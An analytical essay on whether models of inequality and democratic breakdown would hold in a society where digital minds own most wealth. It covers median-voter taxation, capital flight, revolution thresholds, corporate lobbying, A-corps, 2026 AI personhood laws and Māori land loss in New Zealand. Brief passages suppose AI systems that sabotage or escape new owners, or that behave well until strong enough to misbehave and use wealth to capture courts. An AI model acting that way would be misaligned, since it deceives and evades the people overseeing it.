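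Extrapolating to a Gini coefficient of 99.9 means assuming that the curve continues at higher values of a quantity already in the data. Digital minds would also introduce something the data have never contained. Suppose researchers have tested a drug in people at doses from 10 to 50 milligrams. Predicting the effect of 500 milligrams in a person is an extrapolation in degree, while predicting the effect of 30 milligrams in a horse is an extrapolation in kind, even though 30 is in the middle of the tested range.

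The second type is easy to miss because the numbers can look ordinary. With ten billion humans and ten billion digital minds, the 99.99 to 0.01 split gives a Gini coefficient of about 50, which is within the range of existing democracies and so passes the convex-hull test for a single variable. The published curve gives a risk of 17%, and the alternatives give 17% and 14%. A researcher who checked only for model dependence would find little and might trust the result.

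But in every country with a Gini coefficient near 50, both the rich and the poor were human. Copying digital minds also changes the coefficient, so for this split the published equation gives a risk of 85% with ten million digital minds and 0.7% with 100 trillion.

King and Zeng warn that their tests assume the researcher has chosen the right variables and measured them validly. If we add a variable D for the inclusion of digital minds, which is 0 throughout the data, any question about digital minds falls outside the hull, whatever the Gini coefficient. The Gower distance is undefined because its formula divides by the variable's range, which is zero. The bound doesn't help either, because it depends on how steeply risk could change with D, and the data place no limit on that rate of change.

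A fair objection is that every prediction involves something new. One could define a variable for any recent invention, set it to 0 for all earlier years and declare the historical data irrelevant. Most such inventions probably make little difference to the relationship under study, and researchers are right to ignore them. A new variable belongs in the equation only if there is some reason to think it matters.

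There are several reasons to doubt that the curve would hold for a society with digital minds. One is that Rau and Stokes's explanation of democratic erosion depends on disappointed voters. A Gini coefficient of 50 could lead poor humans with votes to elect a leader who attacks the courts, but if the poor were digital minds who could not vote, they could not elect such a leader at the same level of inequality, however resentful they were.

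## Whether political models of wealth conflict apply to digital minds

Poor humans with votes and poor digital minds without them could react very differently to the same wealth gap. To compare such cases, we need a model, meaning a stated series of steps from unequal wealth to a political outcome. There are no data on digital minds, but we can ask whether each step would hold for them. Three models dominate research on wealth and democracy. In one, poor voters tax the rich; in another, owners can move their wealth out of reach; and in the third, a poor majority can threaten revolution.

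All three respond to the old fear that universal suffrage is incompatible with property. The historian and politician Thomas Macaulay made this argument to the British Parliament in 1842, and Karl Marx, who opposed private property, reached the same conclusion a few years later (Boix 2023, *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*). A century later, the richest countries had both universal suffrage and private property.

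### Voting to tax the rich

The earlier example of a single tax rate with equal payments to everyone follows Meltzer and Richard's *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981). If the rate is t and mean income is ȳ, a voter who earns y pays ty and receives tȳ, so anyone who earns less than the mean gains. Under majority rule the voter with the median income decides, and the median is usually below the mean because a few incomes are very high.

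So far the argument proves too much, as Meltzer and Richard point out, because the decisive voter would keep raising the tax until all incomes were equal. Their solution is that people work less when taxes are higher, which lowers the mean. The decisive voter's preferred rate is the one at which

ȳ + t × (dȳ/dt) = y

The left side is how much a slightly higher tax adds to the payment each person receives, after allowing for the fall in mean income (dȳ/dt is negative). The right side is how much the higher tax adds to the decisive voter's own tax bill.

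To get numbers from this, suppose that a tax of 30% lowers every income by 30%, a tax of 40% lowers it by 40%, and so on. If the decisive voter earns a fraction k of the mean, the condition becomes 1 − 2t = k(1 − t), which gives

t = (1 − k)/(2 − k)

The five people in the earlier example have a median income of $30,000 and a mean of $40,000, so k is 0.75 and the tax rate is 20%. A decisive voter with no income would choose 50%, the rate that raises the most money, and one who earned the mean or more would choose zero.

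Now take ten billion humans who receive 0.01% of all income, and let the number of digital minds and their rights vary:

| Digital minds | Who votes | Who receives payments | Income per recipient ÷ decisive voter's income | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | everyone | everyone | about 10,000 | 50% |
| 100 trillion | everyone | everyone | about 1 | about 0% |
| 100 trillion | humans | everyone | about 1 | about 0% |
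| 100 trillion | humans | humans | 10,000 | 50% |

In the first row, humans are nearly all of the voters, so they would vote for a tax that gives each of them about 2,500 times what they would have earned without it and raises the human share of all income from 0.01% to half. In the second row, the decisive voter is a digital mind with an average income, who has no reason to vote for redistribution. With ten billion of each, adding one human would produce a tax of 50%, while adding one digital copy would produce a tax of zero.

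The last two rows show that if digital minds cannot vote, the result depends on whether they receive payments. Meltzer and Richard allow for people without a vote, but in their model everyone receives the payment. If 100 trillion digital minds also received it, a human voter would get back only what they paid in. If only humans received it, the pressure to redistribute would be as strong as with ten million digital minds, however many copies there were.

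The law on copying therefore matters as much as the wealth gap. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who duplicates themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. Under that rule, ten million digital minds that copied themselves into 100 trillion would still have ten million votes between them, and the decisive voter would be human.

The 50% tax rate is not a forecast, partly because the model contains no capital or saving. All income in it comes from work, whereas much of what digital minds owned might be computer hardware. The model also limits taxes only because people want leisure and work less when taxes rise. A digital mind that didn't want leisure might work just as hard at a tax of 90%, so humans would vote for a rate above 50%. Alternatively, it might shut down once its after-tax wage no longer covered the cost of its electricity, and the best rate for humans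 could then be much lower.

The model also has a poor record with humans. It predicts that governments redistribute more where incomes are less equal. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* tested this on American states between 1979 and 1991 and found little evidence for it, although a 1983 test by Meltzer and Richard had been more favourable. Luo (2021) also writes that the evidence has generally not supported the model. If a larger gap between mean and median income does not reliably raise taxes in human societies, nobody should be confident that a ratio of 10,000 between them would.

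### Wealth that can leave

The calculation also assumes that the rich stay where they are and pay. The political scientist Carles Boix made their ability to leave central to a theory he published in 2003. In *Empirical Evidence*, a chapter of that work that went online later, Boix (2015) says that income equality and the mobility of assets decide in the long run whether a country is democratic and how violent its politics are. When incomes are fairly equal, the poor demand little and the rich can bear the taxes. Owners of mobile assets need not fear expropriation, so they can accept democracy even if incomes are unequal. The danger arises when inequality is great and wealth cannot move.

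The easier an asset is to move, the less a government can tax it. Suppose an asset earns $100 a year at home, where the tax rate is t, and would lose a fraction σ of its earnings if its owner moved it to a country with no taxes. The owner earns 100(1 − t) by staying and 100(1 − σ) by leaving, so the owner stays as long as t is no greater than σ. The government could take nearly all the earnings of an oil well, which cannot move and so has a σ of 1, but very little of the earnings on money in a bank account, for which σ is close to zero.

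Digital wealth would be a mixture of mobile and immobile assets. A digital mind could probably send a copy of itself abroad in minutes or hours, but it would need a computer there to run on. A data centre is tied to its land, its cooling and above all its power supply, which may take years to build. If digital minds had put their wealth into data centres, they could escape a tax only by abandoning most of what they owned, much like landowners fleeing a land reform. If they had put it into software, patents or shares in foreign companies, σ would be low. Their ability to leave would also depend on whether other countries had spare computing capacity, and a million minds leaving at once would bid up its price.

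In Boix's theory, low σ is good for democracy and bad for redistribution. But with a gap this large, humans might be able to have both a safe democracy and a decent income. If σ were only 0.01, the government could collect 1% of digital income before the owners left. If paid only to humans, this revenue would raise their share of total income from 0.01% to about 1.01%, roughly a hundredfold increase. Among humans, a 1% tax on the rich changes very little for the poor, because the rich do not have thousands of times as much as everyone else put together.

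A tax that low might suit both sides if digital owners could be sure it would stay low. But this year's voters cannot stop next year's voters from raising it to 50%.

### When revolution pays

The third model centres on the inability to make binding promises. In *Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson describe a society in which the rich hold power and the poor are excluded but can threaten revolution, especially in a crisis. The rich try to prevent a revolution by making concessions. In his lecture slides *Political Economy of Institutions and Development*, Acemoglu (2026) derives the condition under which the threat is real.

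Let Y be total income and θ the share of it that goes to the elite, so the poor have (1 − θ)Y. A revolution, if the poor attempt one, always succeeds. It permanently destroys a fraction μ of the economy's productive capacity, and the poor divide what is left, (1 − μ)Y. The elite get nothing. Compared with a life without any redistribution, the poor gain if

(1 − μ)Y > (1 − θ)Y

which simplifies to

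θ > μ

The poor gain from a revolution when the elite's share of income is larger than the share the revolution would destroy. The number of poor people doesn't affect this condition. If the elite receive 60% of income and a revolution would destroy 40%, the poor's income would rise from 40% to 60% of the original total.

Suppose that digital minds are the elite, with θ at 99.99%. Humans, who are the poor, then gain from any revolution that leaves more than 0.01% of output intact. But if digital minds do nearly all the work, driving them out or shutting them down might leave less than that. Suppose digital minds have made the economy G times its present size, and that without them humans would produce what they produce today, which is 1/G of the new total. Then humans gain from revolution only if 1/G is more than 0.01%, i.e. if G is less than 10,000.

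If the elite's share of output is 99.99%, then after thousandfold growth humanity would be living on a tenth of today's output, and a revolution would restore the other nine tenths. After millionfold growth, with the same elite share, humanity would have a hundred times today's output and would lose 99% of it by revolting. The calculation favors revolting because it assumes that humans could still run today's economy. After a few decades of disuse, many of the skills and factories might be gone.

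The humans might instead take over the data centres and keep the digital minds at work. If that destroyed 10% of output, the humans would go from having 0.01% of the old total to having 90%, so they would have a very strong incentive to do it. The model's prediction therefore depends on whether digital minds would work for new owners or would refuse, sabotage the machines or escape. Conscripts and slaves have often worked badly, but a mind designed to be compliant might not.

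The roles could also be reversed, with digital minds doing the work and humans owning everything, as would happen under present law. Then θ is 100%, and the poor gain from revolution as long as anything survives it. If humans contributed little to production, almost everything would survive, because the revolutionaries would be the ones producing it. By this reasoning, digital workers without property would have more to gain from revolt than humans without property. However, the model assumes that the poor want income for themselves, and some digital minds might not.

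### Promises, votes and repression

In Acemoglu's version, the poor can organise only occasionally. The elite can offer them money while the threat of revolution lasts, but everyone knows the payments will stop when it passes. If the threat is rare enough, promises of money won't prevent a revolution, and the elite can do so only by extending the vote. In this theory, democracy gives the poor lasting power, so the rich cannot later break their promise to share wealth.

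The theory applies less well to identical copies with the same goals. They could probably organise at any time, so the threat would be permanent and the elite would have to keep paying whether or not the copies could vote. But humans would depend on having a vote, because they find it hard to organise.

The rich have a further option, which is to repress the poor. Say democracy would cost them 10% of their income in taxes every year, the poor become dangerous in one year out of ten on average, and the rich value next year's income at 95% of this year's. According to Acemoglu's formula, once a threat has arisen they will prefer repression if it costs less than this share of their income in each dangerous year:

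0.10 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.69

The rich would give up as much as 69% of their income in the occasional bad year to avoid losing 10% every year. In a more unequal society, poor voters would choose a higher tax, and the rich would pay more to avoid it. If democracy would cost the rich half their income, the formula gives 3.4, or 340% of a year's income, so they would repress whatever it cost. Acemoglu concludes that democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality, because the poor have no reason to revolt when inequality is low and the rich will not concede when it is very high.

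If the median-voter model were right about taxes, this would be dangerous for a society with a 99.99 to 0.01 split. With a 1% tax, however, repression would benefit the owners only if it cost less than about 7% of income, and it would often cost more. The danger depends on what the owners expect voters to do, and only indirectly on the size of the gap.

The model explains how democracies begin, and this version treats democracy as permanent once it exists, whereas premise 1 concerns how democracies fail. Acemoglu and Robinson do mention that many Latin American militaries staged coups specifically to reduce redistribution, and a rich group weighing its gains and losses as in the model could support a coup. But a coup is a democratic breakdown, and the model includes nothing like an elected leader gradually taking over the courts, so it offers little support for extending Rau and Stokes's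 findings on erosion.

### Diminishing returns and different needs

In all of these calculations, the two sides differ only in income, but another difference between them affects Boix's main reason for optimism. He argues that prosperity protects democracy because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. As a country gets richer, its wealthiest citizens lose less well-being when they lose an election and pay higher taxes, until blocking democracy is no longer worth the effort. In his worldwide data from 1900 to 2017, democracy is more common in rich countries and in equal ones, and inequality matters less as income rises.

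A digital mind might not have diminishing returns of this kind. If doubling its hardware lets it experience nearly twice as much life, as Shulman and Bostrom expect at moderate speeds, then a 50% tax would take away nearly half the life it could experience, however rich it is. Economic growth would therefore not make such a mind less worried about losing elections.

Humans might also be harder to satisfy than the 99.99 to 0.01 proposal assumes. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post written for Arb Research, objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain why 0.01% of resources would be almost as good for humans as 100%. Presumably they rely on diminishing returns, but the post notes that Bostrom had earlier been sceptical of this, because people in such a rich world might have invented expensive new ways to live extremely well. If so,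 humans would go on wanting more, and the compromise would be less stable.

The same post makes a useful objection to the equal payments in the median-voter model. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others do not receive, and few people consider this unfair, because the need is greater. A government could pay humans more than digital minds for the same reason, if human lives do cost more to sustain. The post adds that this difference in cost is widely assumed but that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence for it. Payments according to need could give humans an adequate income even as a small minority, but only if the digital majority voted for such payments, which self-interested voters in Meltzer and Richard's model would not do.

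### Lifespan and speed

The repression formula contains a discount factor of 0.95, which measures how much the rich care about next year. Digital minds could vary much more in patience than humans do.

A mind that expected to live for thousands of years, and cared about each of them, would have a discount factor close to 1, so a permanent tax would matter a great deal to it. Shulman and Bostrom describe the opposite extreme, short-lived minds that their owners delete and replace whenever a better version appears. These minds would have no personal interest in next year's tax rate, though they might care about their successors.

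Thinking speed complicates this. Suppose a mind thinks a thousand times faster than a human and discounts each experienced year by only 1%, which would be very patient for a person. It would experience a thousand years in each calendar year, so it would value something a calendar year away at 0.99^1000, or about 0.004% of its present value. A tax that starts after the next election would hardly matter to such a mind, and neither would the promise of a vote. The same gap in resources could therefore produce a patient, determined elite or one with no interest in politics, depending on how its members experience time.

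Speed also affects bargaining. In the models, each side observes the other's move and then responds. Legislatures take months to pass a law, and in that time fast digital minds could rearrange their assets, hire advocates and copy themselves several times over.

### Dependence on labour

Boix explains much of the history of democracy by the kind of worker owners needed. Early British factories relied on unskilled labour. Wages were low, labour's share of British national income fell from around 60% in 1800 to 45% in 1845, and the owners opposed universal suffrage. Twentieth-century factories needed people who could read instructions and repair machines. Pay rose for the broad middle of society and incomes became more equal. The rich then had less to fear from voters, and employers gained from the public schools and health care voters wanted, because these supplied trained and healthy workers.

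If AI systems replaced human labour entirely, this common interest would disappear. Boix expects that firms which employ only a fraction of the workforce may resist paying for universal programmes of little use to them. He has human owners in mind, but digital owners would have the same reason to resist, since they would not need human workers and might not use the schools, hospitals or pensions themselves.

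If humans instead relied on digital minds for food, medicine and electricity, a human revolution would destroy more of the economy, so μ would be higher and revolt less attractive. But digital minds could also threaten a strike that humans could not survive. Workers have often won concessions by stopping work, including the right to vote in some countries, but no group of workers has ever been able to stop nearly all production at once while needing almost nothing from the rest of society.

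### Whether humans would resent digital wealth

None of the three models includes resentment. A voter in Meltzer and Richard's model cares only about their own consumption and leisure, so other people's wealth matters to them only as a source of tax revenue. Rau and Stokes's explanation of democratic erosion does depend on voters who feel left behind, so to apply it to digital minds we need to know whether the wealth of beings quite unlike themselves would make people feel that way.

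Psychologists since Leon Festinger in the 1950s have argued that people compare themselves mainly with others they consider similar. A clerk tends to envy a colleague's pay rise more than a monarch's palaces. If this holds for digital minds, humans might care little about how rich those minds are, especially if the minds spend their wealth on faster thought rather than on houses with a view. Humans would presumably care more if digital buyers pushed up the price of land and electricity, but the models can account for that as a loss of income.

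Uganda's history gives reason to doubt that being different from the majority protects a rich group. In 1972 Idi Amin expelled most of the country's Asian minority, who ran much of its trade, and gave many of their businesses to soldiers and supporters. He presented this as returning the economy to Ugandans, and the policy was popular with many of them. The owners were easier to attack because they were seen as different. Many of the businesses soon failed under their new owners, which is consistent with the destruction of capacity in the revolution model. But Amin was a dictator, so the case shows that a leader can exploit resentment of a rich minority, not that voters in a democracy would demand expropriation.

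The Asian minority were also visible neighbours, shopkeepers and employers. Digital minds might be nearly invisible, or they might talk to most humans every day. Opinion surveys on AI rights can record how people feel about the idea now, but respondents who have never lost a house or a job to a digital mind are reacting to an imagined situation. Even if people agree that a conscious AI deserves legal protection, we learn little from that about whether they would accept it owning most of the country.

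### Power without resemblance

So far the differences between humans and digital minds have been reasons to distrust the models. The opposing view is that these differences hardly matter, because anyone with enough resources, human or digital, can buy political power, for example by buying a newspaper or hiring a lobbying firm at the same price as anyone else.

American campaign finance gives this some support. The richest 0.01% of households supplied between 10 and 15% of contributions to federal campaigns until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012, according to figures Boix cites. He warns that AI could make its beneficiaries rich enough to block redistribution, and even democracy, while they remain a small minority of voters. Parties need money to compete at all, although candidates with less of it sometimes win.

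Acemoglu presents a formal version, based on a model he developed with Robinson. Each member of an elite can spend money on influence, and φ measures how much power a unit of spending buys. The citizens' power comes from their numbers and varies at random, and in a democracy they have an additional advantage, η. Whichever side has more power chooses the policy. In the main version of the model, giving citizens the vote does not change how often the elite get their way, because the elite spend η/φ more, which cancels the citizens' advantage.

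This argument can apply to an elite of digital minds as well as a human one, but it depends on how many separate interests the elite have. Suppose that spending $1 million raises the chance of winning a policy worth $100 billion by 0.01 percentage points, making the spending worth $10 million to the elite as a whole. If the elite have 100 members who share the gain equally, a member who pays the $1 million alone gets back $100,000 on average, so each waits for the others to pay. A single owner would get back the full $10 million on average. A million digital copies with exactly the same goals would behave like a single owner, which would make them more powerful than a human elite with the same wealth. The research on human inequality may therefore understate the danger in this respect.

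One reason to think the opposing view goes too far is that, in the model, the elite spend money on politics only if controlling policy would make their wealth more profitable. They are landowners who earn more from each unit of land when they can hold down farm workers' wages, so those with more land have more to gain and spend more. Digital minds who had no use for human labour would gain nothing from low wages, and if they also paid low taxes, they might have little reason to spend anything on politics. Conflict over land, energy or the right to make copies would give them a reason to spend.

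The other reason is that law can affect how much political power money buys. Acemoglu considers a version in which each unit of spending buys less power in a democracy than in a dictatorship. The elite then no longer fully cancel out the vote, and they win less often under democracy. Many countries already ban political donations from foreigners, and a legislature could apply a similar ban to digital minds or to anyone who spends on their behalf. Such a ban would be hard to enforce against a group that employed most of the country's lawyers and owned the computers that kept its accounts, so the legislature would probably have to pass it before the wealth gap grew large.

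## Corporations and colonial New Zealand as comparisons

Every modern democracy already has rich legal persons that are not human and cannot vote. A corporation can own land, sign contracts, sue and outlive its founders. It can also form subsidiaries, each a separate legal person, which is the nearest thing in existing law to copying oneself. Rau and Stokes's regressions use Gini coefficients for household income, so they leave out corporations.

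### How corporate money becomes influence

US nonfinancial corporations held roughly $50 trillion of assets in the early 2020s, according to the Federal Reserve's Financial Accounts. Households had a net worth of roughly $150 trillion, but the figures overlap because much of household wealth is shares in those corporations.

In *The Business of America Is Lobbying* (2015), the political scientist Lee Drutman put reported corporate spending on lobbying at about $2.6 billion a year, more than Congress spent on running the House and the Senate. Large companies and their associations spent $34 for every dollar that unions and public-interest groups spent.

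Corporate lobbying can bring high returns. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a greatly reduced tax rate. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz calculated in 2009 that firms that had lobbied for the change saved more than $220 in tax for each dollar they spent on lobbying. Their calculation counts the whole saving as a return on lobbying, although Congress might have passed some version of the law without it.

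Companies can also spend money on elections. US federal law has barred them from giving to candidates since 1907, but in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they may spend as much as they like on political advertising if they do so independently of candidates. The majority reasoned that the government may not restrict political speech just because the speaker is a corporation.

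The ruling also voided bans in about half the states, which let researchers measure its effect. In *The Business of American Democracy* (2016), Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams compared state elections before and after 2010 in states that had banned such spending and states that had not. They subtracted the change in the states without bans to remove the national swing to the Republicans in 2010. They estimated that the ruling raised a Republican candidate's chance of winning a seat in a state's lower house by about 4 percentage points, and by 10 or more in some states.

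The comparison assumes that both groups of states would have swung equally without the ruling, which is doubtful because many states redrew their districts during this period. The ruling also let unions spend, so the estimate combines the effects of corporate and union spending. Still, it is good evidence that legal persons without a vote can affect who wins elections.

*Citizens United* is also relevant to whether a legislature could stop digital minds from spending money on politics. If speech deserves protection whoever the speaker is, an American ban might be unconstitutional. But in 2012 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on election spending by most foreign nationals, so it accepts some limits based on who is paying. A court could treat digital minds like corporations or like foreigners.

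### The humans behind the company

Humans own and direct corporations, so the fact that American democracy has coexisted with enormous ones for more than a century offers only limited reassurance about digital minds. Shareholders elect the board, and Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person. If a company wins a tax cut, the gain eventually goes to people, though very unevenly, since the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of the shares that households hold. A conflict between corporations and voters is therefore mostly a conflict between some humans and others, and many people on the corporate side also vote, use the roads and worry about their children's schools.

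A digital mind that owned property would keep the gain for itself. It would also be harder to discipline than a corporation, because deleting a digital mind with interests of its own might be more like an execution. When a court dissolves a corporation, it harms no one except the owners, creditors and staff.

Corporations show that a legal system can cope with property owners that never die, divide at will and cannot vote, but not that it could cope if no humans ultimately owned or controlled those owners.

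### A-corps

*How to Count AIs* proposes the A-corp, a company owned by humans but managed by AI. The owner would give an AI manager a master digital key. The manager could then issue narrower permissions to other AI systems, such as permission to make purchases of up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check these permissions automatically against a public registry.

An A-corp could not escape liability by blaming a subordinate system that had used its credentials. A victim could sue the A-corp and collect from its assets. Its human owners, like ordinary shareholders, would normally lose no more than their stake, although courts could make them pay more if they had committed fraud or left the A-corp with too little money. Registration would be voluntary at first, but the paper argues that the law should eventually require it for AI systems that act in public.

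Formally, all of an A-corp's wealth would belong to its human owner, who could take the money out as dividends and close the company. *How to Count AIs* suggests that an owner might prefer to let a successful AI manager use some of the company's assets for the AI's own goals, as a kind of salary. The owner could presumably withdraw that permission, so the salary would be closer to an allowance than to property.

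AI systems might still control wealth they don't own. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means observed that when thousands of people each own a few shares, the managers run the company largely as they please. An AI manager with a million small shareholders could have similar freedom, including over the lobbying budget. Official statistics would then show digital minds' share of wealth as zero, even though AI systems decided how to use much of that wealth.

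*How to Count AIs* considers a related danger, that A-corps would supply resources to an AI system that behaves well only until it is strong enough to misbehave. It answers that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that courts could at least see wealth held in a registered company and confiscate it. This is an advantage over hidden wealth, but only if the company's wealth has not already been used to capture the courts and legislatures.

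### The law in late 2026

No country seems to let an AI system own property in its own name, and some American states have passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A forum post, *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, counts Tennessee as the fourth. Tennessee's legislature had passed its bill by April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), and the governor signed it, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026), although The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June.

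Refusing personhood to AI systems does not necessarily rule out A-corps, because the legal person in an A-corp is the company. According to a summary by BillTrack50, a bill in Oklahoma would have denied personhood to AI systems while preserving it for corporations that already had it. The state's House approved the bill by 94 votes to 2, and by April a committee had also recommended passing it, according to JD Supra. The bill does not appear to have become law. HPPR reported in *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) that its sponsor was talking in June about reviving some of his ideas on AI in future bills.

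Ohio's bill goes further and, as introduced, would bar AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. That would make an A-corp very hard to run. The bill was still pending in June.

Other state laws assign the consequences of AI to humans and ordinary companies without mentioning personhood. Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that it caused the harm autonomously, as The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) explains. In Arkansas, a person who directs a generative AI tool owns what it produces, according to Mondaq's *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws*.

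Argentina is the main country moving in the other direction. In May 2026 President Javier Milei submitted a bill to create a new type of company that AI systems could operate, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Milei called these companies "non-human corporations", but the bill requires a human administrator and makes the company liable for damage its AI systems cause, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. It also requires a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to Stanciuc's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). This liability requirement is stricter than the A-corp proposal, in which owners normally risk only their stake.

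The Argentine plan was still a bill on 27 September, when critics quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) warned that it would let companies avoid responsibility. Even if it passes, humans will still own the companies.

None of the American exclusion laws has an expiry date, but they could change quickly. A legislature can repeal any of them, and the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, had a challenge to Utah's law pending in June.

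### Colonisation as a precedent

Corporations developed within legal systems that humans had designed and continued to control. Colonized peoples are a darker comparison, because they lost control of the legal system they lived under. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, suggests that the closest precedent for extreme disruption by AI is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. Colonial governments took land and children, and suppressed religious rituals, hunting and fishing, and traditional political institutions. Many communities could then neither continue their old way of life nor find a place in the new economy.

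Carvalho, an economist, fears that human skills could collapse in a similar way. Suppose an AI program improves from beating half of all programmers to beating 85% of them. Fewer students will learn programming, so the same program may beat 95% of the next generation without improving. Young people will also have fewer skilled adults to learn from, and employers will have more reason to automate.

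He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, in which the colonisers' role falls to a human elite rather than to digital minds. This elite controls AI and no longer needs other people's work. As revenue from wage taxes disappeared, governments would depend on AI companies for money and have to bargain with them over what to fund. To apply the comparison to digital minds that own property, we have to extend it beyond his argument.

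New Zealand is a useful test because Māori had protections that many people would want for the weaker party in a future with digital minds: a treaty that guaranteed their property, a court that issued legal titles, and reserved seats in an elected parliament.

### Land and votes in New Zealand

From February 1840, more than 500 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. In the English text, they ceded sovereignty, and the Crown guaranteed them "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of their lands, forests and fisheries for as long as they wished to keep them. But almost all of them signed the Māori text, which gave the Crown a lesser power of government and confirmed the chiefs' authority. The treaty also gave the Crown the sole right to buy Māori land.

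The Crown used this right in 1848 to buy a large part of the South Island for £2,000, setting aside only about 6,400 acres for the sellers. War followed in the North Island, and the government used the New Zealand Settlements Act 1863 to confiscate land from tribes it regarded as rebels, including some that had not fought. It confiscated about 1.2 million acres in the Waikato region, according to the Waikato Raupatu Claims Settlement Act 1995, in which the Crown apologised.

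Much of the remaining land passed through the Native Land Court, which Parliament set up under acts of 1862 and 1865. Māori communities held land in common, with overlapping rights to live, plant and fish on it. The court converted these rights into titles that individuals could sell:

1. Any claimant could ask the court to decide who owned a block of land. Everyone else with a claim had to attend or risk losing it.
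2. Hearings could keep families in a distant town for weeks. They had to pay for food and lodging as well as for surveys and court fees, and many went into debt.
3. Under the 1865 act, the court usually put no more than ten names on a title, even if hundreds of people had rights in the land. The ten became its legal owners and could sell it.
4. An act of 1873 required the court to list every owner, but buyers could then acquire the shares one at a time.

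Henry Sewell, who had been the colony's first premier, told Parliament in 1870 that the purpose was to open the North Island to colonisation and break up communal ownership. The court could achieve this without violating anyone's title, because it created titles that people in debt could sell.

Māori gained parliamentary representation in the same years. The constitution of 1852 gave the vote to men with enough property, which excluded most Māori because they owned land communally. The Maori Representation Act 1867 created four Māori seats and let all Māori men over 21 vote for them, twelve years before all European men could vote. But these were only four of 76 seats, and in proportion to their population Māori should have had about fifteen.

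By 1890 the four seats were roughly proportionate, because immigration had reduced the Māori share of the population to about 6% and the House had shrunk to 74 members. The four Māori members still could not block a law. In 1894 Hōne Heke Ngāpua, the member for Northern Maori, introduced a bill that would have let Māori govern their own land. So many members walked out that the House no longer had a quorum, and it rejected the bill two years later. The courts offered little help either, since the chief justice had dismissed the treaty as "a simple nullity" in 1877.

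The table shows how much land Māori still owned. The acreages are rounded from estimates that historians commonly use, and the population shares come from censuses and estimates. The last column gives the Gini coefficient, calculated with the earlier formula for two groups as the difference between a group's share of resources and its share of the population.

| Year | Māori land, million acres | Share of all land | Māori share of population | Two-group Gini for land |
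|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 66 | nearly 100% | 98% | 0.02 |
| 1860 | 21 | 32% | 41% | 0.09 |
| 1891 | 11 | 17% | 6% | 0.10 |
| 1939 | 4 | 6% | 5.5% | about 0.01 |

Māori lost about 94% of their land in a century, yet the coefficient never rose above about 0.10, and it was as low at the end as at the beginning. In 1891 they still had more acres per head than the settlers, because immigration had increased the number of settlers from about 2,000 in 1840 to more than 600,000, dividing the settlers' land among more people. Copying digital minds could affect the statistics in the same way. The acreage also overstates what Māori had left, since much of it was steep or remote, and settlers already leased some of the best of it.

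### A democracy that survived

New Zealand has had an elected parliament since 1854. While Māori were losing their land, the country became one of the most democratic in the world. All European men could vote from 1879. In 1893, New Zealand became the first self-governing country to give women the vote, including Māori women. A dataset that recorded only coups and elected leaders' attacks on the courts would show New Zealand as a success.

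Democracy also worsened some of the losses, because most voters wanted farms. The Liberal governments after 1891 broke up large settler estates and helped people of modest means buy land. They also bought Māori land for settlement, about 3 million acres by 1911 according to the historian Tom Brooking. The same policy could make settlers more equal while leaving Māori with less.

The survival of a regime is therefore a poor measure of whether a weaker group within it is safe. One case is enough to show that a regime can survive while such a group is harmed, but not to show how often this happens. Anyone worried about humans in a society with digital minds should ask what humans would still own and whether they could block laws that took it from them, as well as whether elections would continue.

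More representative institutions would not have been enough either. One of Carvalho's remedies for the power of AI elites is sortition, choosing some legislators by lot. This would weaken the influence of campaign money, but a group with 6% of the population would still get only about 6% of those seats. If digital minds could vote and humans were a small minority, humans would need a veto, or rights that the majority could not repeal.

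The survival of New Zealand's institutions eventually helped Māori. In 1975 Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal to investigate breaches of the treaty, and ten years later it let the tribunal consider claims going back to 1840. The 1995 settlement with the Waikato tribes was worth NZ$170 million. There are now seven Māori seats, and about 5% of the country is still Māori land. Redress was possible because there was still a parliament and a Māori electorate to press for it, but it came more than a century late and returned only a small part of what Māori had lost.

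### Where the comparison fails

Conquest and disease explain much of what happened to Māori. Britain had more than 10,000 troops in New Zealand at the height of the wars, and the Māori population fell from perhaps 80,000 in 1840 to about 42,000 in 1896, largely because of introduced diseases. Without the army and the epidemics, Māori would have had more votes and more bargaining power. Digital minds would not carry diseases like smallpox or measles, but they might have other ways to weaken humans.

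Both peoples were also human. They traded, married and had children together, and settlers could recognise hunger in a Māori family because they knew it themselves. Later governments could apologise partly because they accepted that Māori had always been their moral equals. Humans and digital minds, by contrast, might never agree on what counts as a harm. But settlers and Māori needed the same farmland, while digital minds might mainly want electricity and computer hardware. Humans and digital minds would then have less to fight over, except where power stations and data centres competed for land.

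It is also unclear whether humans would be in the position of Māori or of the settlers. If digital minds multiplied and gained the vote, humans could end up like Māori in 1890, with valid titles and proportionate representation but no way to stop the majority. However, Māori had to live under institutions the settlers brought, whereas humans already control the parliaments, courts and armies that digital minds would live under. Humans would be in the settlers' position if they kept that control and gave digital minds a few reserved seats and property they could be pressed into selling.

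## What case studies and mechanisms can still teach

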